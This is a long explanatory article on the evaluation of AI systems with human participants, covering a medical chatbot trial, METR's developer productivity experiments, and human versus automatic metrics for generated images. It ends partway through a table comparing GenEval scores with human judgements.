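The first drop, of 18 to 32 points, happened because the models received less information than the full scenario contained. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

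Small differences in wording could greatly change a chatbot's advice. Two participants with the brain-bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Lying down was poor advice even without that detail, because the symptoms both participants reported can also be signs of meningitis, which was on the doctors' list.

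The models made other mistakes that had little to do with missing information. In two of the 30 conversations, the model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, it first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the participant provided more details. In one conversation, the model gave a participant in Britain an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

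The second drop was larger. Participants kept at most about half of the relevant suggestions they received, even assuming that every correct final answer came from the chatbot. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random would have worked almost as well. Asked about their choices, some participants gave reasons unrelated to symptoms, such as that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others did better, and one guided Llama 3 back to the right explanation after it had misinterpreted the symptoms of kidney-stone pain.

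### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Developers usually measure a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions relevant to the ten scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a widely used benchmark. The models mostly scored above 60%, which is roughly the passing standard for human candidates. But in several scenarios where a model scored above 80% on the exam questions, fewer than 20% of the participants using it gave the right answer. Across scenarios, exam scores and participants' results were largely uncorrelated. Some of the exam scores are imprecise, since only six questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned the brain bleed, so the study could have missed a weak correlation. However, the gap between exam scores and participants' results is too large to be explained by the small number of questions.

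The team then replaced the participants with simulated patients, much as other researchers have used simulated customers. They gave GPT-4o a scenario and told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, describe the symptoms in everyday language, consult one of the three models and answer the two questions. They ran ten conversations for each combination of model and scenario, 300 in total.

Simulated patients chose the right care in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, well above the figures for human participants. They chose care about as accurately as the models alone (56.3%), so on average the simulation reproduced none of the loss in accuracy that occurred with people.

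A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it identified the scenarios that people find hard. To test this, the researchers fitted a line that predicts people's accuracy in each scenario from the simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 0 means the simulation has no predictive value, and a slope of 1 means ten extra points of accuracy in simulation go with ten extra points among people.

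| Model consulted | Slope for choice of care | Slope for naming conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The slopes for choice of care may be slightly more useful than Bean and colleagues suggest in calling them only weakly predictive. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patients chose correctly either every time or never, so a slope of 0.33 means that people did about 33 percentage points better in the scenarios where the simulated patients always succeeded than in those where they always failed. That would help a developer find difficult scenarios, though with only ten scenarios the estimate is very uncertain. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' scores did not indicate which scenarios people would find hard.

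The all-or-nothing results also show that repeated runs of one simulated patient vary little compared with people. The trial simulated patients with a single model and a short set of instructions, so a better simulation may be possible. *SIM-UT*, a framework published in October 2026, tests medical chatbots with simulated users. Running the same comparison with people would show how far its results can be trusted.

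### Newer models, written scenarios and healthy participants

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether people using them would do better. Their caution seems justified for naming conditions, because the older models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could add at most five points. Any large improvement for users would have to come from models that ask better questions or give clearer answers, and newer models may well do both.

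The choice of care leaves more room for improvement, because the old models were wrong in over 40% of cases. Recent evidence is mixed. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, which recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) adds that, in the same study, borderline recommendations shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the case description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms. But the study used written cases, and the format of the question can affect the result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and other newer models on cases written both in an exam-style format and as ordinary patient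 messages, and attributes part of the measured failure to the exam format. None of these studies had people use the advice to make a decision.

A second objection is that the participants weren't ill. They had no pain or fear to make them careful, and each earned £2.25 for taking part. The researchers used written scenarios to avoid putting sick people at risk and to give everyone a case with a known answer. As with the people who played customers, pretending to be ill could bias the result in either direction. A real patient has a stronger reason to describe everything, but may not have noticed a symptom that the written scenario mentions. The objection applies less to the comparison between groups than to the absolute scores, because the control group was pretending too.

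Dropouts are unlikely to explain the result, because they were spread fairly evenly across the groups. Of the 101 people who left before finishing, after the groups were formed, 20 were in the control group and 25 to 30 were in each of the others.

### People with symptoms of their own

Doctors ask about symptoms rather than relying on patients to know which ones matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the doctor's questions were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A chatbot that interviewed its users might therefore recover much of what Bean's participants left out.

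*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested a diagnostic chatbot with 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app who described their own symptoms. The researchers, at Google, randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot, all built on Gemini but given different instructions. The basic version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. Two versions worked through the standard questions that doctors learn to ask, and two chose their own questions. At the end, the chatbot listed possible diagnoses. The researchers counted the list as accurate if the first five included the diagnosis that the participant said a healthcare provider had given them.

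All four interviewing versions were significantly more accurate than the basic one, by an average of about 28%. The versions with standard questions reached 77.5% and those that chose their own questions reached 72.1%, a difference that chance could explain. Since the improvement came from the instructions, it supports the view that much of the first loss in the Oxford trial was avoidable. The result also partly addresses the concern about healthy participants, because people with real symptoms also gave a chatbot too little information when they led the conversation.

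The study did not measure the second loss, because it scored the chatbot's list and not what users believed or did after reading it. The list of five diagnoses also gave users more to sort through than the roughly two that Bean's participants received. The accuracy figures cover only the roughly 9% of people who reported a diagnosis. In a blinded comparison, the chatbot's lists were more accurate than those of doctors, but the doctors had only the transcript and couldn't ask their own questions.

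*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found in a randomised study that people with their own health questions rated a chatbot that asked for more context as more helpful than an ordinary one. These ratings, like the GPT-4o users' recommendations of chatbots, don't establish that anyone made a better decision.

No published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford comparison with current models, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed. The closest trial is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which compared people using an LLM with people using a search engine. It enrolled 6,360 participants and finished in July 2025, but its results don't seem to be out yet.

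### Systems that question a simulated case

Some of the most impressive medical results come from tests without a patient or member of the public. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which an LLM plays a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests and challenge each other. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and in 80% of a separate set of emergency cases. Сизов's Ukrainian news article *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026) reports that general physicians working alone with reference materials solved 36% of the difficult cases. It adds that such cases normally go to specialists or teams, who weren't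 part of the comparison, and that stronger underlying models account for much of the improvement.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test. The system or physician starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. An LLM called the Gatekeeper holds the complete case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it specifically. At first it replied "Not Available" when the file had no answer, but this revealed that the request was not leading toward the diagnosis. The researchers therefore had it invent a result consistent with the rest of the case. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

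A second LLM rates how well the final diagnosis matches the published one on a five-point scale, where 4 or more counts as correct. Its ratings agreed well with doctors' ratings, with a kappa of 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the physicians'. The test also adds up the price of every examination ordered, so a system can't look good by ordering all of them.

This design measures whether a system can choose the right next question and stop at the right time, which the Oxford trial could not measure. It removes both points at which Bean's participants lost information. The Gatekeeper never forgets a symptom or misunderstands a question, and the diagnosis goes straight to a judge, so no one has to believe it or act on it.

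| Study | Source of the facts | Who leads the questioning | Whose answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | A healthy person with a written scenario | The person | The person's |
| Breda and colleagues | A person with symptoms | The chatbot, in four of five versions | The chatbot's |
| Nori and colleagues | An LLM with a case file | The system or a physician | The system's or the physician's |

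An 83% success rate in the last design is therefore compatible with the low scores in the first. A hospital could learn more from the Gatekeeper test, since its doctors would gather the findings and weigh the diagnosis. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a hospital study. Tests of chatbots that people use alone still need to combine a system that leads the interview with a score for what the person then decides. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a trial now recruiting, comes close to this. It compares a structured chatbot interface with a standard one, and aims to reduce both incomplete descriptions of symptoms and misreadings of the advice.

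## Software developers working with and without AI

The medical trial could have a control group because its participants had little reason to mind doing without a chatbot. A growing share of software developers do not want to work without AI. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, has run two trials in which developers did some of their work with AI and some without. The first, in early 2025, produced a surprising but usable result. METR considers the data from the second, which began in August 2025, unreliable.

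### A coin flip for every task

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial. The 16 participants were experienced developers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

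1. The developer describes a real piece of work that the project needs, such as fixing a bug.
2. The developer forecasts how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decides whether the developer may use AI.
4. The developer does the work, usually while recording the screen, and submits it to the project, where another contributor typically reviews it.
5. The developer reports the time spent, including any changes after the review.

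Developers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI couldn't change what counted as a task. Some earlier trials had counted lines of code or finished changes, and AI can raise both by making code wordier or splitting one change into several. Each developer also worked both with and without AI, so differences in speed between developers mattered less.

The researchers estimated the effect of AI with a regression, which in simplified form is

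log T = a + b · A + c · log F

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the forecast without AI. The percentage change in time is e^b − 1. Including the forecast made a considerable difference. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the developers had also expected those tasks to be slightly harder. After adjusting for this, the increase was 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The trial had 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI and 110 without.

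### Slower work that felt faster

The developers' forecasts implied that a task taking 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with it. After the trial, they believed the figure had been 80, but the measured figure was 119. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting 61 and 62 minutes respectively. The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

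The screen recordings suggest that the extra time went to writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. These took up a larger share of developers' time with AI, while writing code and looking things up took a smaller share. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, and Becker and colleagues warn that newcomers to a project might have gained from the same tools. Those tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are also long out of date.

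Surveys still rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, and such estimates proved wrong here. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Researchers can't correct the new answers by subtracting the old error, because that error may have changed along with the tools.

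### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second trial, which had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks and used the same coin flip.

| Participants | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
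| Second trial, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group's result alone shows that AI saved time. There is stronger evidence that the effect has changed since the first trial. If these are 95% intervals and the estimates are independent, the results for the first trial and the returning developers are about 2.3 standard errors apart, which would be unusual if nothing had changed. However, six of the original 16 developers did not return, and those six may not be typical.

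According to METR (2026), more developers now say they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even when they choose the tasks and get $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. The first trial paid $150 an hour, so the pay cut probably contributed to this reluctance, though METR's interviews suggest that higher expectations of AI were the main reason.

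The comparison among the remaining tasks is still fair if developers hold back a task before the coin flip decides whether they can use AI on it, but not if they abandon one afterwards. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers give up on the hardest of these tasks, work without AI looks faster than it is.

The time spent on each task had also become harder to record. A developer may give a task to an AI agent, work on something else for an hour, then check the result. The developer could record a few minutes for the first task or more than an hour, depending on whether they count the hour spent on other work. When several agents run at once, the hours overlap further.

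METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much.

### Ten tasks, with some held back

An invented example shows how holding back tasks hides the benefit. A developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. The table gives the minutes per task with an early AI tool and with a better one.

| Tasks | By hand | Early tool | Better tool |
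|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| D and E | 100 | 90 | 55 |
| F to J | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| **Time saved on all ten** | | 19% | 41% |
| **Time saved without A, B and C** | | 10% | 20% |
| **Time saved without A to E** | | 10% | 10% |

If the developer holds back A, B and C, the trial measures a saving of 10% with the early tool, when the true figure is 19%. With the better tool it measures 20% instead of 41%, so the error grows from 9 points to 21. In general,

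error = q · (g_w − g_s)

where q is the share of the by-hand time that the withheld tasks account for, g_w is the saving on those tasks, and g_s is the saving on the tasks submitted. A better tool often widens the gap between g_w and g_s, because it improves most on the tasks that suit it. It also tends to raise q, since more tasks become tedious to do by hand. If the developer holds back D and E as well, the trial measures a 10% saving with the better tool, exactly what it measured with the early one, although the true saving has more than doubled.

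The gap would close if a tool saved the same large share of time on every task, but by then hardly anyone might agree to work without it. Losing the most enthusiastic users has the same effect as losing the tasks where the tool helps most.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), by a writer who goes by TFD, tried to estimate the size of this error from METR's published data. TFD calculated a time saving of 6% over the whole sample, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the largest gains in the data, which raised the estimate to 20%. TFD says this is a rough guess. It is not an upper limit, because a task that shrinks from 20 hours to two saves 90%, far more than the gains TFD used for the missing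 data.

Including every withheld task could instead overstate the time AI saves. If the developer would never have done A, B and C by hand, nobody would have spent the 100 minutes counted for each. A note by METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who completes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. The same work would now take six hours, a 33% gain in productivity. But the engineer now completes four documents and eight code changes a day, which would once have taken 12 hours, a 50% gain.

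If the engineer chooses tasks sensibly, the gain in value lies between these figures. In a second example, where code changes become five times as fast, the limits are 67% and 200%. The choice of tasks therefore affects the answer more as AI improves, even if every developer cooperates fully.

### Fixed tasks and shorter trials

METR lists giving everyone the same task as one alternative, so that developers can't choose what to submit. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server as quickly as they could, with or without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Those with Copilot were about 56% faster. Becker and colleagues object that such a task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the text used to train the AI. A shared task also gives no advantage to someone who has known a project for years, as the developers in METR's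 first trial had. Half of the participants still have to work without AI.

METR's latest experiment avoids that last difficulty by letting everyone use AI. In the pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot counted only active human time, so METR also didn't have to decide how to treat the hours when an agent works alone.

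However, the pilot measures only the advantage of one model over another on a single task, not how much either helps compared with working without AI. To estimate that benefit, researchers could link a series of such comparisons to an older trial that had a group without AI. But the calculation would have to assume that the ratio from each comparison holds for other tasks, and errors would accumulate with each link.

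Developers may also agree to give up AI if the trial lasts only a few days, particularly for higher pay. Close supervision over a short period would leave fewer unfinished tasks. However, such a trial excludes projects that take weeks, which may offer some of the largest time savings. It can also miss slower effects on the developers themselves. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 developers in which AI assistance lowered comprehension scores, except when people used it for explanations rather than to do the work. A trial that measures only time would miss this effect.

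Another option is to randomly assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none. Developers then know in advance whether they can use AI on a particular task, which removes one reason to withhold tasks from the study. But people who dislike doing half their work without AI are even less likely to join a study that might require them to do all of it without AI.

This design also needs many more participants, because it compares different people. If developers' typical times on similar work had a standard deviation of 50% of the average, a trial that split 57 developers into two groups would have a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. Having each person complete more tasks would not reduce that margin, but adjusting for differences in speed could. Large companies have enough developers for such trials. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises an earlier randomised trial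 with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large firm, which found an average gain of 26%, mostly among junior staff.

### Watching what developers do

Researchers can also observe developers who use AI as they please. Nobody has to give it up, and the data can cover far more people and kinds of work. But without random assignment, other changes over the same period can look like effects of AI.

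Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after their projects began using AI agents. Their reviews of other people's code became faster, less detailed and more lenient. A control group of 228 developers in projects with no agent activity changed in the same way, so the timing of the changes is not enough to attribute them to the agents. Some developers in the control group may also have used AI, since a project's records may not show whether someone asked a chatbot for help.

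Company data can show effects that a trial of single tasks would miss. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the amount of finished software did not rise to match. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. METR's trials counted the time that developers spent responding to a review, but not the reviewer's own time, so they could have recorded a larger saving than the team as a whole gained.

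Estimates from code output depend heavily on assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding took up a share β of researchers' time before AI, and AI speeds up nothing else, a standard economic model gives

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and U is the increase in research output per person. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. With β = 0.3, it would be only 1.9. AI-written code may also be longer for the same function. Ten developers in METR's first trial wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate is very imprecise. Dividing the eightfold increase by that factor lowers U to about 2.1. Kwa's own central estimate is 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

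METR also looked for evidence inside Anthropic, where it had access to information that outsiders lack, and published the results in November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Other researchers therefore can't check most of the evidence behind those conclusions.

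## Generated images judged by people

METR's trials could measure hours, although developers found them hard to record. Generated images have no comparable measure. Countless pictures would satisfy a request for "a man on his bike with his friend riding on the back", so a person has to judge a new picture because a program can't compare it with a stored answer.

### Four qualities that can come apart

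People judge a single image mainly on its realism (whether it could pass for a photograph), its match to the request, and its appeal (whether they like looking at it). They can judge a fourth quality, variety, only across a set of images. For example, someone who asks for eight pictures of a house may want eight different houses.

A generator can do well on one quality and badly on another. *DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used automatic judges to rank 12 generators separately on prompt match, appeal and perceptual quality, which covers flaws such as blur and distortion. FLUX.2-klein-9B came first for prompt match but ninth for appeal. Z-Image-Turbo came first for perceptual quality but last for appeal. SDXL, a much older model, came last for prompt match but second for appeal. The winner on a single overall score would have depended on how the three qualities were weighted.

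### The Fréchet Inception Distance

For years, the most popular automatic metric for generated images was the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, its features, and FID measures how much the features of the two sets differ:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

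- μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the real and the generated images. The first term is the squared distance between these averages.
- Σ_r and Σ_g are covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies within a set and which features vary together.
- Tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The second term is zero when the two covariance matrices are equal, and grows as they diverge.

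Lower scores are better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (m_r − m_g)² + (s_r − s_g)², where m is an average and s a standard deviation. Suppose this feature is −1 in half of the real images and +1 in the other half, so its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Generated images | Average | Standard deviation | FID | What people would notice |
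|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same values as the real images | 0 | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| The same images, compressed differently | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | Nothing |
| Only the most typical images | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Less variety, if they saw the whole set |
| 96% at 0, 2% at −5 and 2% at +5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Mostly similar images and a few very odd ones |

FID can therefore change when people see no difference, and can stay at zero when the difference is obvious. Earlier research found a real case similar to the compression example, in which resizing and compressing images hardly affected how they looked but changed their FID considerably.

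### Real or fake

Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *HYPE*, measured the realism of generated images by asking evaluators on Mechanical Turk to judge images one at a time as real or fake.

In the timed test, patterns of noise followed each image to erase the afterimage. The exposure started at 500 milliseconds, then became shorter after correct answers and longer after mistakes, staying between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. It was meant to settle where the evaluator was right about 75% of the time, and that exposure became the score. Evaluators need a longer look to judge more convincing images correctly, so a higher score is better. Each evaluator judged 450 images in about an hour.

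The untimed test used 50 real and 50 generated images, and the evaluators knew the proportion. Its score was the percentage of images they labelled wrongly. A score of 50% meant they did no better than guessing, and a score above 50% meant the generated images looked more real than the real ones. With 30 evaluators earning about $12 an hour, the timed test cost about $360 per generator and the untimed test about $60.

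| Generator | Width of the faces | Timed test | Untimed test | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, typical faces only | 64 pixels | 439 ms | 50.7% | 131.7 |
| ProGAN | 64 pixels | 364 ms | 40.3% | 2.5 |
| BEGAN | 64 pixels | about 100 ms | 10.0% | 67.7 |
| WGAN-GP | 64 pixels | about 100 ms | 3.8% | 43.6 |
| StyleGAN, typical faces only | 1,024 pixels | 363 ms | 27.6% | 13.8 |
| StyleGAN, full range | 1,024 pixels | 241 ms | 19.0% | 4.4 |

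The cheaper test ranked the generators in the same order as the timed one and also separated the two weakest, which had both scored at the timed test's lower limit. StyleGAN's apparently perfect 50.7% was for 64-pixel images, a size at which even a photograph has little detail. StyleGAN fooled people much less often with large faces.

If a generator is scored by how often judges mislabel images, a judge who clicks at random makes it look perfect by getting half of them wrong. Zhou, Gordon and colleagues therefore admitted only judges who had correctly labelled at least 65% of both the real and the fake images in a qualifying round, and then paid them two cents for each correct answer.

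To check the score's consistency, the researchers recalculated it 10,000 times, each time drawing 30 evaluators at random from their group, allowing repeats. With the large faces, 95% of the results fell between 22.9% and 32.4% for the typical faces and between 15.5% and 22.4% for the full range. Resampling shows how much a score depends on which of these evaluators took part, but not whether a newly hired group would give the same answers.

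Across the six rows of the table, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues found almost no correlation between the untimed score and FID (−0.03, where −1 would be ideal because a low FID is good). But this result depends heavily on one row, the small StyleGAN faces, which fooled people most often and had by far the worst FID. Without that row, the correlation is −0.80. With so few generators, neither figure is reliable. On pictures of five kinds of object, including lemons and French horns, the correlation was −0.28, so FID predicted people's judgments only weakly there too.

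The two sets of large StyleGAN faces came from the same generator. For the typical faces, the researchers kept its random inputs near the middle of their range, which makes the faces more ordinary and less varied. People mistook more of these faces for photographs, yet FID got worse, as it did for the typical images in the invented example. FID probably got worse because the faces were less varied, which someone judging one face at a time can hardly notice. FID and the human judgments may both have been accurate measures of different qualities.

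People also often disagree about individual images. *Approximating Human Judgment of Generated Image Quality* (Kolchinski, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) found that people agreed on whether a generated face was real 65.5% of the time for ProGAN and 58.9% for StyleGAN. Its automatic predictor matched people's labels about as often. This is an easy standard to meet, since two people labeling at random would agree half the time.

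### What 37 papers left out

How informative human judgements are depends on how researchers collect and describe them. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers on image generators. Seventeen used only automatic metrics. The other 20 had people judge the images but often left out details needed to interpret the results.

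| Detail | Papers that gave it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Number of images | 18 |
| Number of raters | 11 |
| Instructions to raters | 5 |
| Ratings per image | 4 |
| Pay | 3 |
| Requirements for raters | 2 |
| Agreement between raters | 0 |

Ten papers had people choose the best of several images, nine had them rank images, and three had them rate images on a numerical scale. Many papers used fewer than 100 images per generator.

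### How wording and recruitment changed the ratings

Otani and colleagues then tested two versions of a rating form on 200 captioned images, half photographs and half generated by Stable Diffusion. One version had ordinary labels for a five-point scale and asked about general quality. The other had specific labels, such as "Has a few minor discrepancies", and asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The specific wording raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.26 for how well the image matched its caption and from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism.

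For realism, the new wording changed the question as well as clarifying it. An attractive but obviously artificial picture might score high for general quality and low for looking real. Part of the higher agreement may therefore come from the new question being easier.

The choice of raters mattered at least as much. The researchers posted the specific version on the same day with different entry requirements, and three people rated each image.

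| Requirements, besides being an adult | Alpha for realism | Alpha for match | Median time per image | Realism of Stable Diffusion | Realism of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, good record on Mechanical Turk | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 s | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| The same, and an English-speaking country | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 s | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| The same, and a short skills test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 s | 2.71 | 4.32 |
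| "Master" status, which Mechanical Turk awards | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 s | 2.65 | 4.58 |

For the same images, the rating gap between Stable Diffusion and photographs was about 1.0 point when raters had to meet the least selective requirement and 1.9 when they were Masters. A paper that reported the average rating without saying who gave it could have made Stable Diffusion look nearly twice as close to photography.

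Otani and colleagues preferred a rating scale to pairwise comparison, the method that public voting sites use. Comparisons need a baseline that every study shares, and baselines soon go out of date in this field. They accept that comparisons are easier for raters and tend to give more consistent answers. Using a scale also assumes that raters' standards stay the same, and evidence from chatbots suggests that they may not. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that, for models that hadn't changed, the share of comparisons in which people called both answers bad rose by an average of 1.4 percentage points a month.

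### The CLIP score and FID against 15,000 ratings

FID doesn't measure whether an image matches the request, so researchers often pair it with the CLIP score. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, turns an image and a text into two vectors (lists of numbers) that point in similar directions when the image and text belong together. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, with negative values set to zero and the rest usually multiplied by 2.5.

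Otani and colleagues compared both metrics with people's ratings of four generators and of real photographs, using 1,000 captions and three ratings per image.

| Images | Realism, rated 1–5 | Match, rated 1–5 | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 4.49 | 4.78 | – | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion | 3.09 | 4.35 | 32.2 | 0.78 |
| GLIDE | 2.56 | 2.96 | 39.8 | 0.68 |
| CogView2 | 2.19 | 3.55 | 29.6 | 0.68 |
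| LAFITE | 1.77 | 3.73 | 34.5 | 0.82 |

CogView2 had the best FID, though people found its images less realistic than those of Stable Diffusion and GLIDE. LAFITE's images matched the captions better than the photographs did, as measured by the CLIP score. LAFITE had been trained directly to increase CLIP similarity, which probably raised its score without improving the pictures to the same degree. Stable Diffusion, which had no such training, also scored slightly above the photographs, so the CLIP score was already of little use for evaluating strong generators in 2023.

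The study also examined how many images and ratings such a comparison needs. When the researchers repeatedly drew small samples of captions from the 1,000, the generators' ranking often changed. They give a minimum of more than 100 captions where they describe this experiment, but more than 500 in their survey. The right number depends on how close the generators are. In a separate test with 60 ratings per image, Stable Diffusion sometimes scored higher than real photographs for how well they matched their captions when only a few ratings were sampled. That test used 13 captions on which raters had already disagreed, so ordinary images would probably give steadier results. For small studies, the researchers suggest a lead of more than 0.5 points as a cautious threshold for calling one generator better.

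To make later studies easier to check, Otani and colleagues published a reporting template. They filled it in for their own experiment like this.

| Item | Their entry |
|---|---|
| Captions | 1,000 |
| Ratings per image | 3 |
| Different raters | 148 |
| Images tested | Four generators and real photographs |
| Type of rating | Five-point scale |
| Qualities rated | Realism and match |
| Platform | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
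| Requirements for raters | Adults with Master status |
| Pay | $0.05 per task |
| Interface and instructions | Screenshots |
| Agreement (alpha) | 0.41 for realism, 0.48 for match |

The template has no row for how a team chose which images to show raters. A team could generate ten images per caption, show raters only the best one, and still mislead readers with every row filled in. The researchers avoided this in their own study by showing images without any selection.

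### How GenEval fell behind the generators

Newer metrics check the content of an image more directly. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses an object detector, a program that finds and names the objects in a picture. The benchmark has 553 short prompts about objects, colours, numbers and positions. If the prompt is "a dining table", the detector has to find a dining table in the generated image. CLIP identifies an object's colour when the prompt specifies one, and a program works out relative positions from the boxes the detector draws.

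When the benchmark came out, its results matched human judgements on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the raters were unanimous. Many developers adopted it as a main test of their generators. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked whether it still worked by collecting 23,226 human judgements of images from eight generators, three for each image. The table gives the percentage of correct images for seven of the eight generators.

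| Generator | According to GenEval | According to people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
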